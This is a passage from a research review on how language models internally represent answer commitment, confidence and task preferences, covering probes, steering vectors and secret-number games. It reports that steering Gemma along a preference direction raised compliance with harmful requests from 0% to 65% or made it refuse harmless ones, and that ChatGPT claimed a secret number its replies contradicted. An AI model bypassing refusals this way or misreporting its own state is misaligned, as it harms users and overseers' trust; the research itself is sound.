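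Gao and colleagues also compared two steering directions, this time without the extra token. One was the average difference between prompts with the two instructions, both ending in the same letter. The other kept the instruction the same and contrasted the right letter with a wrong one. Pushing the state backwards along the instruction direction reduced accuracy less. With the weaker push, accuracy across GLM's layers averaged 69.7% for the instruction direction and 48.9% for the letter direction. In Qwen, the averages were 81.6% and 76.0%. This could suggest that task framing is largely separate from the choice of an option.

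But the researchers always used the first wrong letter in alphabetical order, which is A unless the correct answer is A. The direction from wrong to right therefore mostly pointed away from the letter A. With the stronger backward push, GLM's accuracy was exactly 21.48% at 18 of the 35 layers they tested, and Qwen's fell to the same figure at one layer. A model that printed the same letter every time would get a constant score like this. The experiment probably compared an instruction with a letter, and provides little evidence about how either relates to the option the model prefers.

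## Commitment: how settled a choice is, whichever answer it favours

An option's content, place and letter each identify the answer a model favours, but not how strongly the model favours it. For example, a model can favour "black" by a wide margin or a very small one.

*Answer concentration* measures that strength without depending on which answer leads. It is the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible answers:

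concentration = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

Each square is the chance of drawing the same answer twice, so the sum is the chance that two independent samples from the model agree. The log-odds margin compares only two answers, and here it is positive when Argentina leads:

| Argentina | Chile | Concentration | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | +2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.82 | −2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |

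Swapping the two probabilities reverses the sign of the margin but doesn't affect the concentration. A probe trained to predict the signed margin can therefore do fairly well just by detecting which answer leads. On yes-or-no questions, it might detect only a leaning towards "yes".

The difference also limits what a linear probe can find. If a hidden state contained only the signed margin, as a single number, a linear probe's score would rise or fall steadily as the margin went from −2.2 through 0 to +2.2, so it couldn't give both settled cases a higher score than the tie. If a linear probe does recover concentration on such data, the state must contain something besides the signed margin.

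The absolute value of the margin measures the strength of a preference, but only between two answers. If a model gives Argentina 0.45, Chile 0.05 and five other countries 0.10 each, the margin between Argentina and Chile is 2.2, although the concentration is only about a quarter. The drawback of concentration is that its lowest value depends on the number of answers. A concentration of 0.5 is a tie if there are two answers, but if there are a hundred, it means that one or two of them have most of the probability.

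Yu and colleagues estimate concentration from a sample of replies, because a model could write too many different replies to add up all their probabilities. If nine out of ten replies give one answer and the tenth gives another, 36 of the 45 possible pairs of replies agree, so the estimate is 0.80. For multiple-choice questions, they instead use the model's scores for the letters, averaged over every way of assigning the letters to the options.

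### The Answer-Basin hypothesis

In September 2026, Yu and colleagues proposed the *Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, which says that a model's hidden states are organised by the probabilities it gives to its answers. An answer's *basin* is the set of all continuations that give that answer, and its *mass* is their total probability. The hypothesis makes one claim about the state before the answer and another about the state after it:

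- **Before the answer**, at the last token of the prompt, there is a direction along which states line up in order of concentration. The direction is the same for all questions.
- **After the answer**, at the last token of a candidate answer appended to the question, there is a shared direction along which the candidates for each question line up in order of mass.

Only the claim about the prompt concerns commitment alone. After the answer, the difference between two candidates' positions shows which one the model prefers and how strongly, much as the signed margin does.

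To test the claim about the prompt, the researchers trained linear probes on 500 questions from each of three datasets: GSM8K (school maths problems), BBQ (stereotypes) and SafetyBench (multiple-choice questions about safety). They then checked, for pairs of new questions, how often the probe gave the higher score to the question with the higher concentration. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

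| Model | GSM8K | BBQ | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.8% | 70.5% | 68.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77.6% | 73.9% | 68.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 75.5% | 63.5% | 70.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 78.2% | 74.5% | 63.4% |

All of these results beat chance, but they fall far short of the hypothesis's ideal of a perfect ordering. It is also unclear what the probes detect. On BBQ and SafetyBench, the researchers calculated concentration from prompts that listed the options, but applied the probes to hidden states from prompts that left them out. The probes therefore couldn't have detected the result of comparing the listed options. They may have detected something about the question that tends to make the later choice easy.

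### When the model prefers a wrong answer

Models usually prefer correct answers, so a probe trained to detect correct answers may instead detect preferred ones. Yu and colleagues separated the two by training one probe on pairs of answers where the model strongly preferred the correct answer, and another on pairs where it strongly preferred the wrong one. The labels always marked the correct answer as positive. Both probes then chose answers to the same new questions.

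The researchers tested four models on school science, BBQ and SafetyBench, comparing the probes with a baseline that chose the answer whose wording had the highest average log-probability per token. In all 12 combinations, the probe beat the baseline if the model had preferred the correct answers in the training data and did worse if it had preferred the wrong ones. If the probes had found a direction for correctness itself, the two kinds of training data should have given similar results.

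The effect was weaker when a model reasoned before answering. Qwen2.5-3B wrote 128 solutions to each of 188 maths problems, and each probe picked one solution per problem. The probe trained on conflicting pairs still picked a correct solution for 70.7% of the problems, against 78.7% for the other probe. A probe that chose the model's least preferred answers would have done much worse, so preference doesn't explain everything these probes learned.

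Another experiment trained the probes only on pairs of wrong answers, labelled by which one the model preferred. On school science questions, the probes still picked the correct answer 70% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for the baseline. They were probably picking the answer the model preferred, which was usually correct. However, the baseline is easy to beat because it penalises unusual wording.

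The effect of steering also depended on which answer the model already preferred. For Gemma-3-4B, the researchers subtracted the average state for wrong answers from the average for correct ones, then added this difference vector to the model's states while it scored answers to new questions. The answer the model already preferred gained more, whether it was correct or wrong. The vector came entirely from questions on which the model preferred the correct answer, so it may have represented preference rather than correctness. A fairer test of a correctness direction would build the vector from equal numbers of questions on which the model prefers the correct answer and questions on which it prefers the wrong one.

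The steering result is more useful as evidence about commitment. A vector that increases the lead of whichever answer is ahead strengthens the preference without changing the answer, as controlling commitment separately from the answer would require. The evidence so far comes from one model and two datasets. The researchers measured only the answers' probabilities, so the vector might also have changed what the model represented about the topic.

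### Commitment and correctness

A model that has learned a popular misconception may give the same wrong answer every time. Its concentration would be close to 1 even though its accuracy was 0. A direction that predicts whether a model will be right is therefore not necessarily a direction for commitment.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, looked for such a direction in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the state at the last token of each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. They then subtracted the average state for questions the model went on to get wrong from the average for those it got right. The score for a new question is

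score = (state − midpoint of the two averages) · direction

where the direction has length one. The scores predicted success poorly in the early layers and stopped improving around the middle of the network.

Without retraining, the direction also predicted whether the models would know which country a city is in, when a notable person was born and which country won an Olympic event. On these datasets, its AUROC was 4 to 22 points higher than the best baseline's. The baselines were the models' stated confidence and classifiers that read only the question's text. One of the text classifiers did slightly better on TriviaQA itself, so hidden states had an advantage only when the method had to transfer to other kinds of questions. The direction also worked for simple sums, but neither it nor any baseline worked well on GSM8K.

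Some of the models occasionally replied "I don't know" without being told they could, mainly on questions with low scores. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the direction also captures confidence. But the direction could also reflect how familiar the subject is, since an obscure name would make errors, inconsistent answers and "I don't know" all more likely. Questions that a model answers wrongly but consistently would help distinguish correctness from commitment, because a correctness direction should give them low scores and a commitment direction should give them high ones.

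The concentration probes did best on GSM8K, where the correctness direction failed, but these results are not directly comparable because only the concentration probes had trained on GSM8K questions. Transfer can also fail between sets of factual questions. In *DECK* (2026), correctness probes for Llama-3-8B scored 0.70 to 0.74 on new TriviaQA questions at all four layers tested. On the SelfAware dataset, they failed at two of those layers and were only slightly useful at the others.

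### Standing by an answer

Developers often ask a model how confident it is and assume that its reply estimates the chance that its answer is correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this assumption. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. In a separate step, each model received its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The models had not been told about this decision when they rated their confidence.

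The ratings predicted the decision better than they predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 AUROC. A score calculated from the probabilities of the option letters showed no reliable difference between the two.

The difference could arise even if confidence ratings measured only correctness. Suppose a rating is a noisy estimate of correctness and the model says "I don't know" whenever the rating is below some threshold. The rating would then predict the decision better than it predicts correctness, because it determines the decision. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that the letter probabilities could predict. In the four models that didn't reason before answering, what remained still predicted the decision (a median AUROC of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). This is good evidence against the threshold explanation if the letter probabilities capture most of the model's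 evidence about whether it is right.

The same pattern appeared in the hidden states of Gemma 4 31B. Immediately after the answer, before the model had read anything about the later decision, a probe predicted that decision with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only about 0.66. The parts of the state related to the decision and to correctness were roughly at right angles. Steering along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often the model withheld its answers.

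Commitment can also mean willingness to stand by an answer, in addition to strength, stability and resistance to intervention. This willingness is related to strength but distinct from it. In the models that didn't reason, the letter probabilities, which measure strength directly, uniquely accounted for a median of 11% of the explained variation in the decision. The more useful of two kinds of confidence rating uniquely accounted for 34%. Much of the rest was shared between the measures.

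Other work supports a distinction between stated confidence and accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) measures accuracy as the share of repeated attempts that a model gets right, and finds that the directions for confidence and accuracy are nearly at right angles. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), steering the state just after the answer changed the confidence that the model later stated, most strongly at layers 21 to 25 in a model whose final layer is number 61. Steering at the first token of the answer had no effect. The model therefore seems to assess its answer as soon as it has finished it, and to use that assessment when it states its confidence.

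### Keeping an answer under pushback

Asking the question again is another way to find out how settled an answer is. *Not One Belief* does this with the correctness probe described earlier, and calls the probe's score the *persistence readout*. The probe's input is the average hidden state across the answer's tokens. *Not One Belief* trains the probe only on first answers, then applies it unchanged after the user has replied.

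On Qwen2.5-7B, the readout fell when the user talked the model out of a correct answer and rose when the model switched to the correct one. It also rose when the model kept a wrong answer, which a measure of truth should not do, so it is called commitment.

This result held for only two of the six models. On questions that the probe hadn't been trained on, the readout rose by 0.32 for wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B kept after being asked again, and by 0.20 for those that Llama-3-8B kept. On Qwen2-7B, it rose by only 0.07, which could be chance. It fell on Mistral-7B, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-14B, although on Qwen2.5-14B it rose when the user agreed with the wrong answer.

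Other measures of confidence did not all change in the same way as the readout, even on Qwen2.5-7B, so they can't all be measuring the same thing. When the user asked each of 200 questions again, the readout rose by an average of 0.15 and the likelihood of the answer's wording by 0.14. Stated confidence fell by 0.10, and the probability the model gave to its answer being true hardly changed.

How firmly the model kept an answer also depended on what the user said. Qwen2.5-7B gave 81 wrong answers that it kept when asked again. Repeating the question up to the fifth turn corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. Stating the correct answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing. The model also gave up 77 of its 119 correct answers when the user stated a wrong one.

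When the user offered the option of abstaining, the model abstained on 94% of the persistent errors and 62% of the correct answers it had kept. Persistence therefore differs from the willingness to stand by an answer, which Kumaran measured. It also differs from the stability that Zhang and colleagues measure within a single piece of reasoning, where no user intervenes. The readout didn't show how hard an answer was to change either. On three other models, it didn't reliably predict which persistent errors would survive after the user stated the correct answer.

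### Whether the signal is only difficulty

Hard questions produce more varied answers, more errors and lower confidence. A probe could predict all three by recognising that a question is hard, without detecting how settled the model's choice is. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) tested this explanation for probes that predict correctness, and the results also call for caution in work on commitment.

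The study uses Ouro-RLTT, a *looped* model with 2.6 billion parameters, which runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. The model solved logic puzzles that asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown given a few facts and rules. Kirin read the hidden states across the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, excluding cases where the model had already stated an answer. A probe on these states predicted, with an AUROC of 0.758, whether the eventual answer would be correct. Predicting this from the probabilities of the 48 tokens gave an AUROC of only 0.515, so the hidden states seemed to add 0.243.

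Most of this advantage disappeared in a test on 1,164 new puzzles. The baseline now included six facts about each puzzle, such as the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof. It reached 0.681, almost the same as the 0.683 for hidden states. Combining the two gave 0.734, an improvement of 0.053 over the baseline, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. The interval depended on how the software split the questions for cross-validation, and it excluded zero in 16 of 31 random splits.

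The hidden states may still have contained information about more than difficulty. A question may be hard for a model because several answers are plausible to it. Controlling for difficulty then also removes part of the commitment researchers want to measure. Kirin similarly warns that the smaller improvement doesn't show what share of the signal is difficulty.

A better control is to compare two attempts at the same puzzle, one that ends in the correct answer and one that doesn't, so that difficulty is held constant. The probe gave the successful attempt a higher score in 74% of 73 such pairs, and the baseline did so in 52%. The timing of the answer might explain this result. The probe was right in 76% of the pairs in which the wrong answer came sooner and in 52% of the others, so it may have detected that the model was answering too quickly.

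A separate language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens predicted success about as well on these pairs, so the information wasn't exclusive to the hidden states. On GSM8K, the probe picked the successful attempt in 53% of pairs, and in 57% on a related version of the model. Both results could be due to chance.

Comparing attempts works only after the model has started to write, because every attempt has the same hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The prompt also fixes how concentrated the answers are. Separating concentration from difficulty at that token therefore requires comparing different questions, different wordings of a question or different models.

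### A secret that the model says it has chosen

The same fact causes a problem when a user asks a model to think of a number without revealing it. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes a game in which the model must secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". If the model later says that it chose option 7, this doesn't show that it had chosen 7 when it wrote "DONE".

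A language model's weights don't change during a conversation, so the tokens so far determine its hidden states, which determine the probabilities of the next token. Only the sampling of each token is random. If two games have the same tokens up to "DONE", they have the same hidden states up to that point, so one can't contain a secret 7 while the other contains a secret 3. If the model later names different numbers in the two games, the difference must have arisen after "DONE".

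Chat systems keep the results of earlier attention calculations in a *key-value cache* to avoid repeating the calculations. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) point out in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* that the tokens and the weights determine everything in this cache too, so a choice that the model never writes down leaves no trace in it.

Shkolnikov tested two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Their later answers ranged across all ten options when they had only output "DONE", but they gave option 8 about 99.9% of the probability when the prompt listed it as their secret choice. That is a concentration of about 0.998, compared with 0.10 if all ten options were equally likely. A model can therefore be highly committed to a secret once the secret is in its context.

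The argument is consistent with a model favouring one number from the start. If the model would say 7 in 95% of games, its concentration is high at "DONE", and a probe might well find the 7 there. But the probe would find the same 7 in every game that began with the same words, including those where the model went on to say 3.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for games in which the secret affects the replies. Suppose the conversation so far fits both "cat" and "car", and the player guesses the letter T. The host must say yes if its word is "cat" and no if it is "car". A model that has only the conversation to go on is equally likely to say yes in either case, so it can't reliably play both games correctly. The proof doesn't rule out a host that uses the same word in every game, since that host could work out its replies without remembering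 a choice.

Baldelli and colleagues played Hangman with language models for four turns, then copied the conversation several times. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others, they asked about five possible words one at a time, including the one it had revealed. To pass, the model had to confirm that word and reject the other four.

Four models that kept no private notes or reasoning passed in 2% to 12% of games. They failed some games by confirming several words and others by rejecting all of them. When the same models could reread their private reasoning from earlier turns, they passed in 82% to 98% of games. This fits the argument about identical histories, because two models that have written different words in their private reasoning no longer have the same tokens. Private reasoning helped less consistently when the model played a patient with a secret illness,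 raising one model's score from 2% to 66% but another's only from 12% to 16%.

Bulls-and-Cows lets researchers find exactly when a host contradicts itself. The host chooses a five-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, it says how many digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere in the number. There are only 27,216 possible numbers, so a computer can check which ones fit all the replies.

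Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games against ChatGPT Voice in November 2026. In every game, ChatGPT said that it had chosen a number, but by some point between the fourth and seventh turns, its replies had together ruled out every possible number. In one game, its first six replies left only 73685. The player guessed 73685, and ChatGPT said that just two digits were in the right place. At the end of each game, the player gave up and asked for the number. In four games, ChatGPT gave a number that contradicted at least four of its earlier replies. In the other, it said that it had forgotten the number.

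A host could avoid contradictions without ever choosing a number. For each guess, it would pick at random one of the numbers that fit its earlier replies and respond as if that were the secret. In simulations, games against this host took an average of 5.92 guesses, the same as games against a host with a real secret. Consistent replies therefore can't show that a host made a choice at the start. Kocakir and Ugurdag suggest having a program outside the model choose the number and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it before the first guess, so the player can check at the end that the number never changed.

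## Preferences that can be read across topics

If a model stores its preferences separately from the topic, a direction learned on some topics should predict the model's choices on others, and pushing states along it should change those choices. Rana's centroids pass the prediction part of this test. In Llama-3.1-8B, centroids built from one type of question identified the answers to other types 91% of the time, against 94% for the usual centroids. But each centroid represents a single answer, such as Argentina, and a more general preference would be shared across questions with unrelated answers.

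Three studies from 2026 look for a preference that can be read across topics: for Yes over No, for one document over another, and for one task over another. Unlike answer concentration, these signals show which option the model favors, so they reflect answer identity at least as much as commitment.

### A Yes or No already in the conversation

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong measures how a model's answer to one question affects its answer to the next. The questions are about 120 things in four domains: activities, foods, animals and social groups. Each domain has six yes-or-no questions, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess dangerous?" Armstrong put one question to a model, inserted "Yes" or "No" as its reply, and then asked another question about the same thing. The effect of the inserted answer is the *coupling*:

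coupling = log-odds of Yes after an inserted Yes − log-odds of Yes after an inserted No

The two conversations differ in only one token, so any difference in the model's later answers must come from that token. The coupling is often negative. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it was positive for just 19% of pairs, so an inserted Yes usually made the model less likely to answer Yes again.

To see how the model stores the inserted answer, Armstrong subtracted one hidden state from another at that token:

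commitment direction = state at "Yes" − state at "No"

Despite its name, this direction represents answer identity, not commitment. It shows only how a model stores an answer it has been given. For every question, one of the two inserted answers is an answer the model didn't favour, so the direction can't show how the model would have chosen.

Armstrong then split each direction into a part shared with other topics and a remainder specific to the question. For a question about chess, the shared direction g is the average commitment direction for questions about foods, animals and social groups, scaled to length one. The split is

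shared part = (commitment direction · g) g

remainder = commitment direction − shared part

The shared part, g, comes from questions that aren't about activities, so activity questions test whether it works in a domain it didn't come from. Armstrong tested this by adding the whole direction, or one part of it, to the state at an inserted "No". A score of 1 means the addition had as much effect as replacing "No" with "Yes".

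| Model | Whole direction | Shared part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.13 | 0.08 | −0.01 |

In most of the 22 models, the shared part produced nearly all of the restored effect. The exception was Gemma-2-27B, where the remainder had as large an effect as the shared part. The total restored effect is low in several models because Armstrong changed the state at only one layer, after attention had already carried part of the answer to later tokens. The split therefore covers only the influence that had not yet reached those tokens.

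Some of what the commitment directions share comes from how they are constructed. At the input, each direction is the difference between the vectors for "Yes" and "No", which is the same for every question, and that difference can persist through the later layers. The shared part might therefore reflect little more than which word is in the conversation. A direction learned from "Yes" and "No" replies would be better evidence of something more abstract if it also worked on "True" and "False" replies.

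The differences between questions' commitment directions also help predict which answers will influence each other, even though adding the question-specific part of a direction to a hidden state usually has little effect. The more closely two questions' directions aligned, the more positive their coupling tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.85 across the 22 models. These fell to between 0.27 and 0.68 after controlling for the similarity of the questions' texts and earlier hidden states. The question-specific part may reflect how the questions are related in meaning, which would also affect how the model answers the second one.

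The same stored Yes can have opposite effects on different questions. Armstrong pushed hidden states a fixed distance along the shared direction and recorded how much each second answer changed. These changes predicted the coupling in 19 of 20 models, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.95. How far the first answer extended along the shared direction predicted almost nothing. The share of positive couplings in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 rose from 12% to 81% when the system prompt made it a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent.

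Erasing the shared direction had a larger effect than adding it at one layer. Armstrong removed it at every token across a band of layers, which left at most 15% of the coupling in the 19 instruction-tuned models. Removing a random direction left 75% or more. The erasure experiment is a weaker test of transfer, though, because here the shared direction came from all four domains and only the particular activities, foods, animals and groups were new.

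The erasure also damaged some models' ability to predict ordinary text, mostly because it altered the first token of the prompt, which many attention heads attend to by default. Leaving that token alone prevented most of the damage. Even then, Qwen3-1.7B reversed its answer to 40% of questions asked on their own, and Qwen3-4B reversed 34%. In these models the direction is partly a general leaning towards Yes or No, so Armstrong couldn't erase the record of an earlier answer without disturbing new ones.

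### Which of two documents the model uses

In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave a model a question and two documents that support incompatible answers, and let the model choose between them. For example, one document dates Ireland's independence to 1922 and the other to 1985. They did most of the work on a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters and repeated part of it on Gemma 3 1B. Small models are less likely to recall the answers without the documents, and Qwen recalled neither answer for 1,131 of 1,386 questions.

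The researchers subtracted the average hidden state for Document 1 answers from the average for Document 2 answers and scored new replies along the resulting direction. In Qwen, the direction worked best at layer 13 of 24, with states averaged over the answer's tokens. Its AUROC for identifying the document the model had used was 0.994. In Gemma, a direction at layer 12 of 26 reached 0.980.

The benchmark always puts the document with the correct answer first, so a direction learned from its original order could reflect truth, position or both. Assefa and Cho therefore ran every question in both orders:

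| Model | Original order | Documents swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.8B | 0.993 | 0.997 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.977 | 0.985 |

The readout therefore works even when the correct answer isn't in a fixed place, but it may still depend on position. Assefa and Cho describe a related readout, built from individual neurons, as tied to document position. If the same is true here, the direction represents something like "the second document", much as the multiple-choice probes in Llama and Qwen picked up an option's place in the list.

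A direction for position would work on any topic but reveal little about what the model prefers. The researchers tested on new questions but did not hold out whole topics. Still, the answers covered different facts, so the direction can't represent one particular answer as Rana's centroids do.

It is less clear that the direction shows a choice in progress. In Qwen, the readout was much weaker at the end of the prompt than at the answer tokens. At the answer tokens, the model has already begun to write, and its states could simply record which document contains those words.

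Steering gives some evidence that the direction does more than this. Assefa and Cho pushed Qwen's states along it at the last 32 tokens of the prompt and around the start of the answer, using 100 questions in both orders. The share of answers from Document 2 rose from 51.5% to 74.7% with the strongest push towards it and fell to 32.2% with the strongest push away. With random directions, the share stayed between 51.0% and 52.3%. The push towards Document 2 switched 41 of the 200 answers to that document and one away from it.

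The effect was much smaller in Gemma, where steering switched the document in 28 of 960 cases, compared with 2 for a random direction. Steering also changed the wording of 83 replies, compared with 39 for the random direction. Both models are very small by current standards, and the evidence that the direction controls the choice is weak in Gemma and stronger in Qwen.

Assefa and Cho also studied whether a model mentions the disagreement. When instructed to mention it, Qwen did so in only 35.3% of 1,500 replies. The best direction for predicting disclosure was at layer 17, just before the reply, with an AUROC of 0.77. On 109 questions where Qwen had not followed the instruction, they steered it with two directions, one towards disclosure and one away from settling on a side. Qwen then mentioned the disagreement on 46 of them. On 27 of those, it also stopped choosing a document, so the combined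 intervention changed both choice and disclosure. The different layers suggest that choice and disclosure are distinct, but they don't show that either can be changed alone.

### Which tasks a model prefers

The most direct test on new topics comes from Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They repeatedly showed a model two tasks and had it choose one to complete. The 6,000 tasks included real requests to chatbots, competition maths problems and harmful requests. From the choices, the researchers estimated a *utility* for each task, using a formula that an earlier forum post from the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, sets out:

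chance of choosing A over B = Φ(utility of A − utility of B)

Φ is a standard curve that converts the gap into a probability. Equal utilities give 50%, and a gap of 1 gives about 84%.

Gilg and colleagues then gave the model each task by itself and trained a linear probe to predict the task's utility from a hidden state at the end of the prompt. The model sees no alternative at that point, so the probe can't be detecting the result of a comparison. To test transfer, the researchers sorted the tasks into 14 topics, trained the probe on 13 and tested it on the one they had left out, for each topic in turn. The scores are correlations between predicted and measured utilities:

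| Model | New tasks, familiar topics | Topics left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

These losses are small, but the topics aren't entirely independent. Harmful requests, legal and security questions, and attempts to manipulate the model count as separate topics, so a probe trained without one of them can still learn from the others.

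A probe might also succeed because the text of a task is enough to predict how appealing the task would be. The forum post tested this with a small text-embedding model. On topics left out of training, predictions from the embedding correlated at 0.35 with Gemma's utilities, compared with 0.82 for predictions from Gemma's own hidden states and 0.63 for those from the base version of Gemma, before its training as a chat model. A commenter objected that the embedding model was too small for a fair comparison, and a much stronger one predicted almost as well as the base model.

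Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in utilities that each method explains. On new topics, this is about 67% for the chat model's states and 40% for the base model's. A good description of the task therefore provides much, but not all, of the signal. Gilg and colleagues used the stronger embedding as their baseline, and the probes for both Gemma and Qwen outperformed it, by a wider margin on topics left out of training.

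### The same task under a different persona

If the probe detects a preference rather than a kind of task, its score should change when the preference changes and the task doesn't. Gilg and colleagues added prompts such as "you adore cheese" and compared the change in the probe's score for cheese-related tasks with the change in the model's choices. The correlation was about 0.95. It was still 0.86 when preferences about the topic and the type of task could conflict, as in a maths problem about cheese given to a model that had been told to hate cheese.

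Other personas differed more broadly in their preferences. The most extreme was an "evil" character who enjoys cruelty. In Gemma, this character's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with those of the default assistant, so a probe that tracked only the assistant's preferences should have predicted them worse than chance. But the assistant's probe predicted them with a correlation of 0.243. This is evidence that the two personas share part of their preference signal, though the probe's predictions account for only about 6% of the variation in the character's utilities.

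That result is also fragile. In the earlier post, a probe from a neighbouring layer and a slightly different token gave a correlation of −0.16 for a version of the same character. When Gilg and colleagues trained a sadistic character into Qwen's weights instead of describing it in a prompt, the assistant's probe again failed, with a correlation of −0.10.

In another test, the researchers wrote replies that carried out harmful or harmless requests and presented them to Gemma as its own. The probe scored the harmless replies 4.52 higher under the default persona and the harmful ones 1.15 higher under the evil persona. The text-embedding baseline did not reverse here, so the words of the conversation alone don't easily explain the result. But the probe's reversal appeared only in Gemma and only at the end of the reply. The baseline did reverse its ranking of true and false statements when the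 prompt told the model to lie, so a reversal by itself doesn't prove that a probe has found the model's own preference.

### Changing which task the model chooses

Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma's choices on 150 pairs of tasks by adding the preference direction to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from the tokens of the other, at layer 23. As they varied the steering from strongly against a task to strongly in favour of it, the chance that Gemma chose that task rose from about 1% to 99%. A random direction had no effect. The forum post had reported a shift of only about 17 percentage points, using a direction learned at layer 31. The later study found that steering works best between layers 17 and 26.

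The direction affected refusals as well as the choice between tasks. Pushing all the tokens along it raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and pushing them the other way made the model refuse harmless ones. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out every explanation based on instruction-following or on how much a task stands out in the prompt. For example, the direction could make the model more likely to choose a task by making that task more prominent.

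The same method failed on the larger Qwen model. At the layers used for steering, its probe predicted utilities better than Gemma's, with a correlation of 0.946 against 0.874, but the difference between pushing for a task and pushing against it was only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. Pushes up to 40 times larger didn't produce a clear trend. The test used only ten pairs of tasks, but an effect close to Gemma's would probably still have shown up.

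*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) suggests one possible reason. In its experiments on truthfulness and sentiment, probes learned directions about 63 to 76 degrees away from the difference between the average states of the two groups being compared, and these directions steered weakly as a result. Qwen's preference probe might have the same problem, although a probe of the same kind steered Gemma almost perfectly. Gilg and colleagues instead suggest that the cause is Qwen's architecture, which sends each token through only some parts of the network.

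### The general part and the rest

Gilg and colleagues also measured more directly how much of Gemma's preference signal is general. They deleted the preference direction from the saved states, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated the process. The new probes predicted utilities almost as well as the original on topics included in training, but their performance on left-out topics collapsed after the first deletion. Gemma's states therefore contain many directions that predict preferences within a probe's training topics, but most of the signal that carries over to new topics lies along a single direction.

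This is the clearest evidence in the three studies that a preference can be read separately from topic. It also shows that a high score on familiar topics can be misleading, since the later probes also scored high but mostly detected features specific to those topics.

However, the model doesn't need the general direction to choose. When the researchers removed it from every token while Gemma was choosing, 98% to 99% of the choices stayed the same. When they removed a random direction instead, 75% to 96% did. Gemma may have used the topic-specific directions or compared the tasks in some other way.

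The stored representation of a Yes or No answer is mostly the same across all four domains, but its effect on the next answer depends heavily on what the next question is. Armstrong is also the only one of the three to intervene with a direction derived entirely from other topics. But the answers in that experiment were inserted, so the result concerns the model's memory of an answer, not a preference it formed.

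Assefa and Cho's direction works across questions and changes some choices, but it wasn't tested on separate topics, so we can't tell how well it would work on them. Gilg and colleagues did predict task preferences on separate topics, but the direction they used for steering came from tasks on every topic. They could complete the test by, for example, training the probe without any maths problems and then using its direction to steer Gemma's choices between two maths problems.

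## At which layer the answer becomes fixed

Gilg and colleagues found that steering changed Gemma's choice of task best between layers 17 and 26, so a choice may stop being open at some depth. Other studies have tried to find that depth, and their estimates run from about halfway through the network to the last few layers. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers use three different clocks. All three apply to a single forward pass, which is one run through the layers and produces one token:

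- The *probe clock* gives the first layer at which a probe can predict the answer.
- The *lens clock* gives the first layer at which the logit lens shows the answer.
- The *control clock* gives the layer from which editing the question's own tokens no longer changes the reply, although editing the last position still does.

The probe clock only requires the state to contain the answer, or something that implies it, in any form. The lens clock requires the answer to be in the output layer's coordinates. The control clock tests what the reply depends on, without reading the answer from the state.

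### One model, three layers

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, measured the control clock in Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. Their prompt listed five countries with their capitals and ended with Russia, which the model completed with "Moscow". They replaced the state at "Russia" with the state at "Japan" from an otherwise identical prompt, one layer at a time. The model answered "Tokyo" when the replacement was made at any layer up to 21. From layer 22 on, it answered "Moscow" again, because the necessary information from "Russia" had already reached the later tokens. They call this the *handoff*.

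Using a probe to find where the answer becomes fixed could give a far earlier layer. At a country's own token, the J-lens ranks that country first or second among all words from layer 1 onward. Each country has only one capital, so a probe at that token could learn to predict "Moscow" from "Russia" long before the model has retrieved the capital.

Lens methods give a later layer. When the question is about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the J-lens shows "Texas" at the last token at layer 25 and "Austin" only after that. The logit lens tends to show answers a layer or two later than the J-lens. A researcher who puts two similar questions to one model could therefore report that the answer appears at layer 1, at layer 22 or after layer 25.

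The Dallas question also shows that a word can be readable at a token where the model doesn't use it. "Texas" is readable with the lens both at "Dallas" and at the last token. Swapping it for "California" at "Dallas", at layer 21, changed the answer to "Sacramento", and swaps of this kind at the city's token redirected 92% to 98% of answers. At the last token, the model didn't use the state's name.

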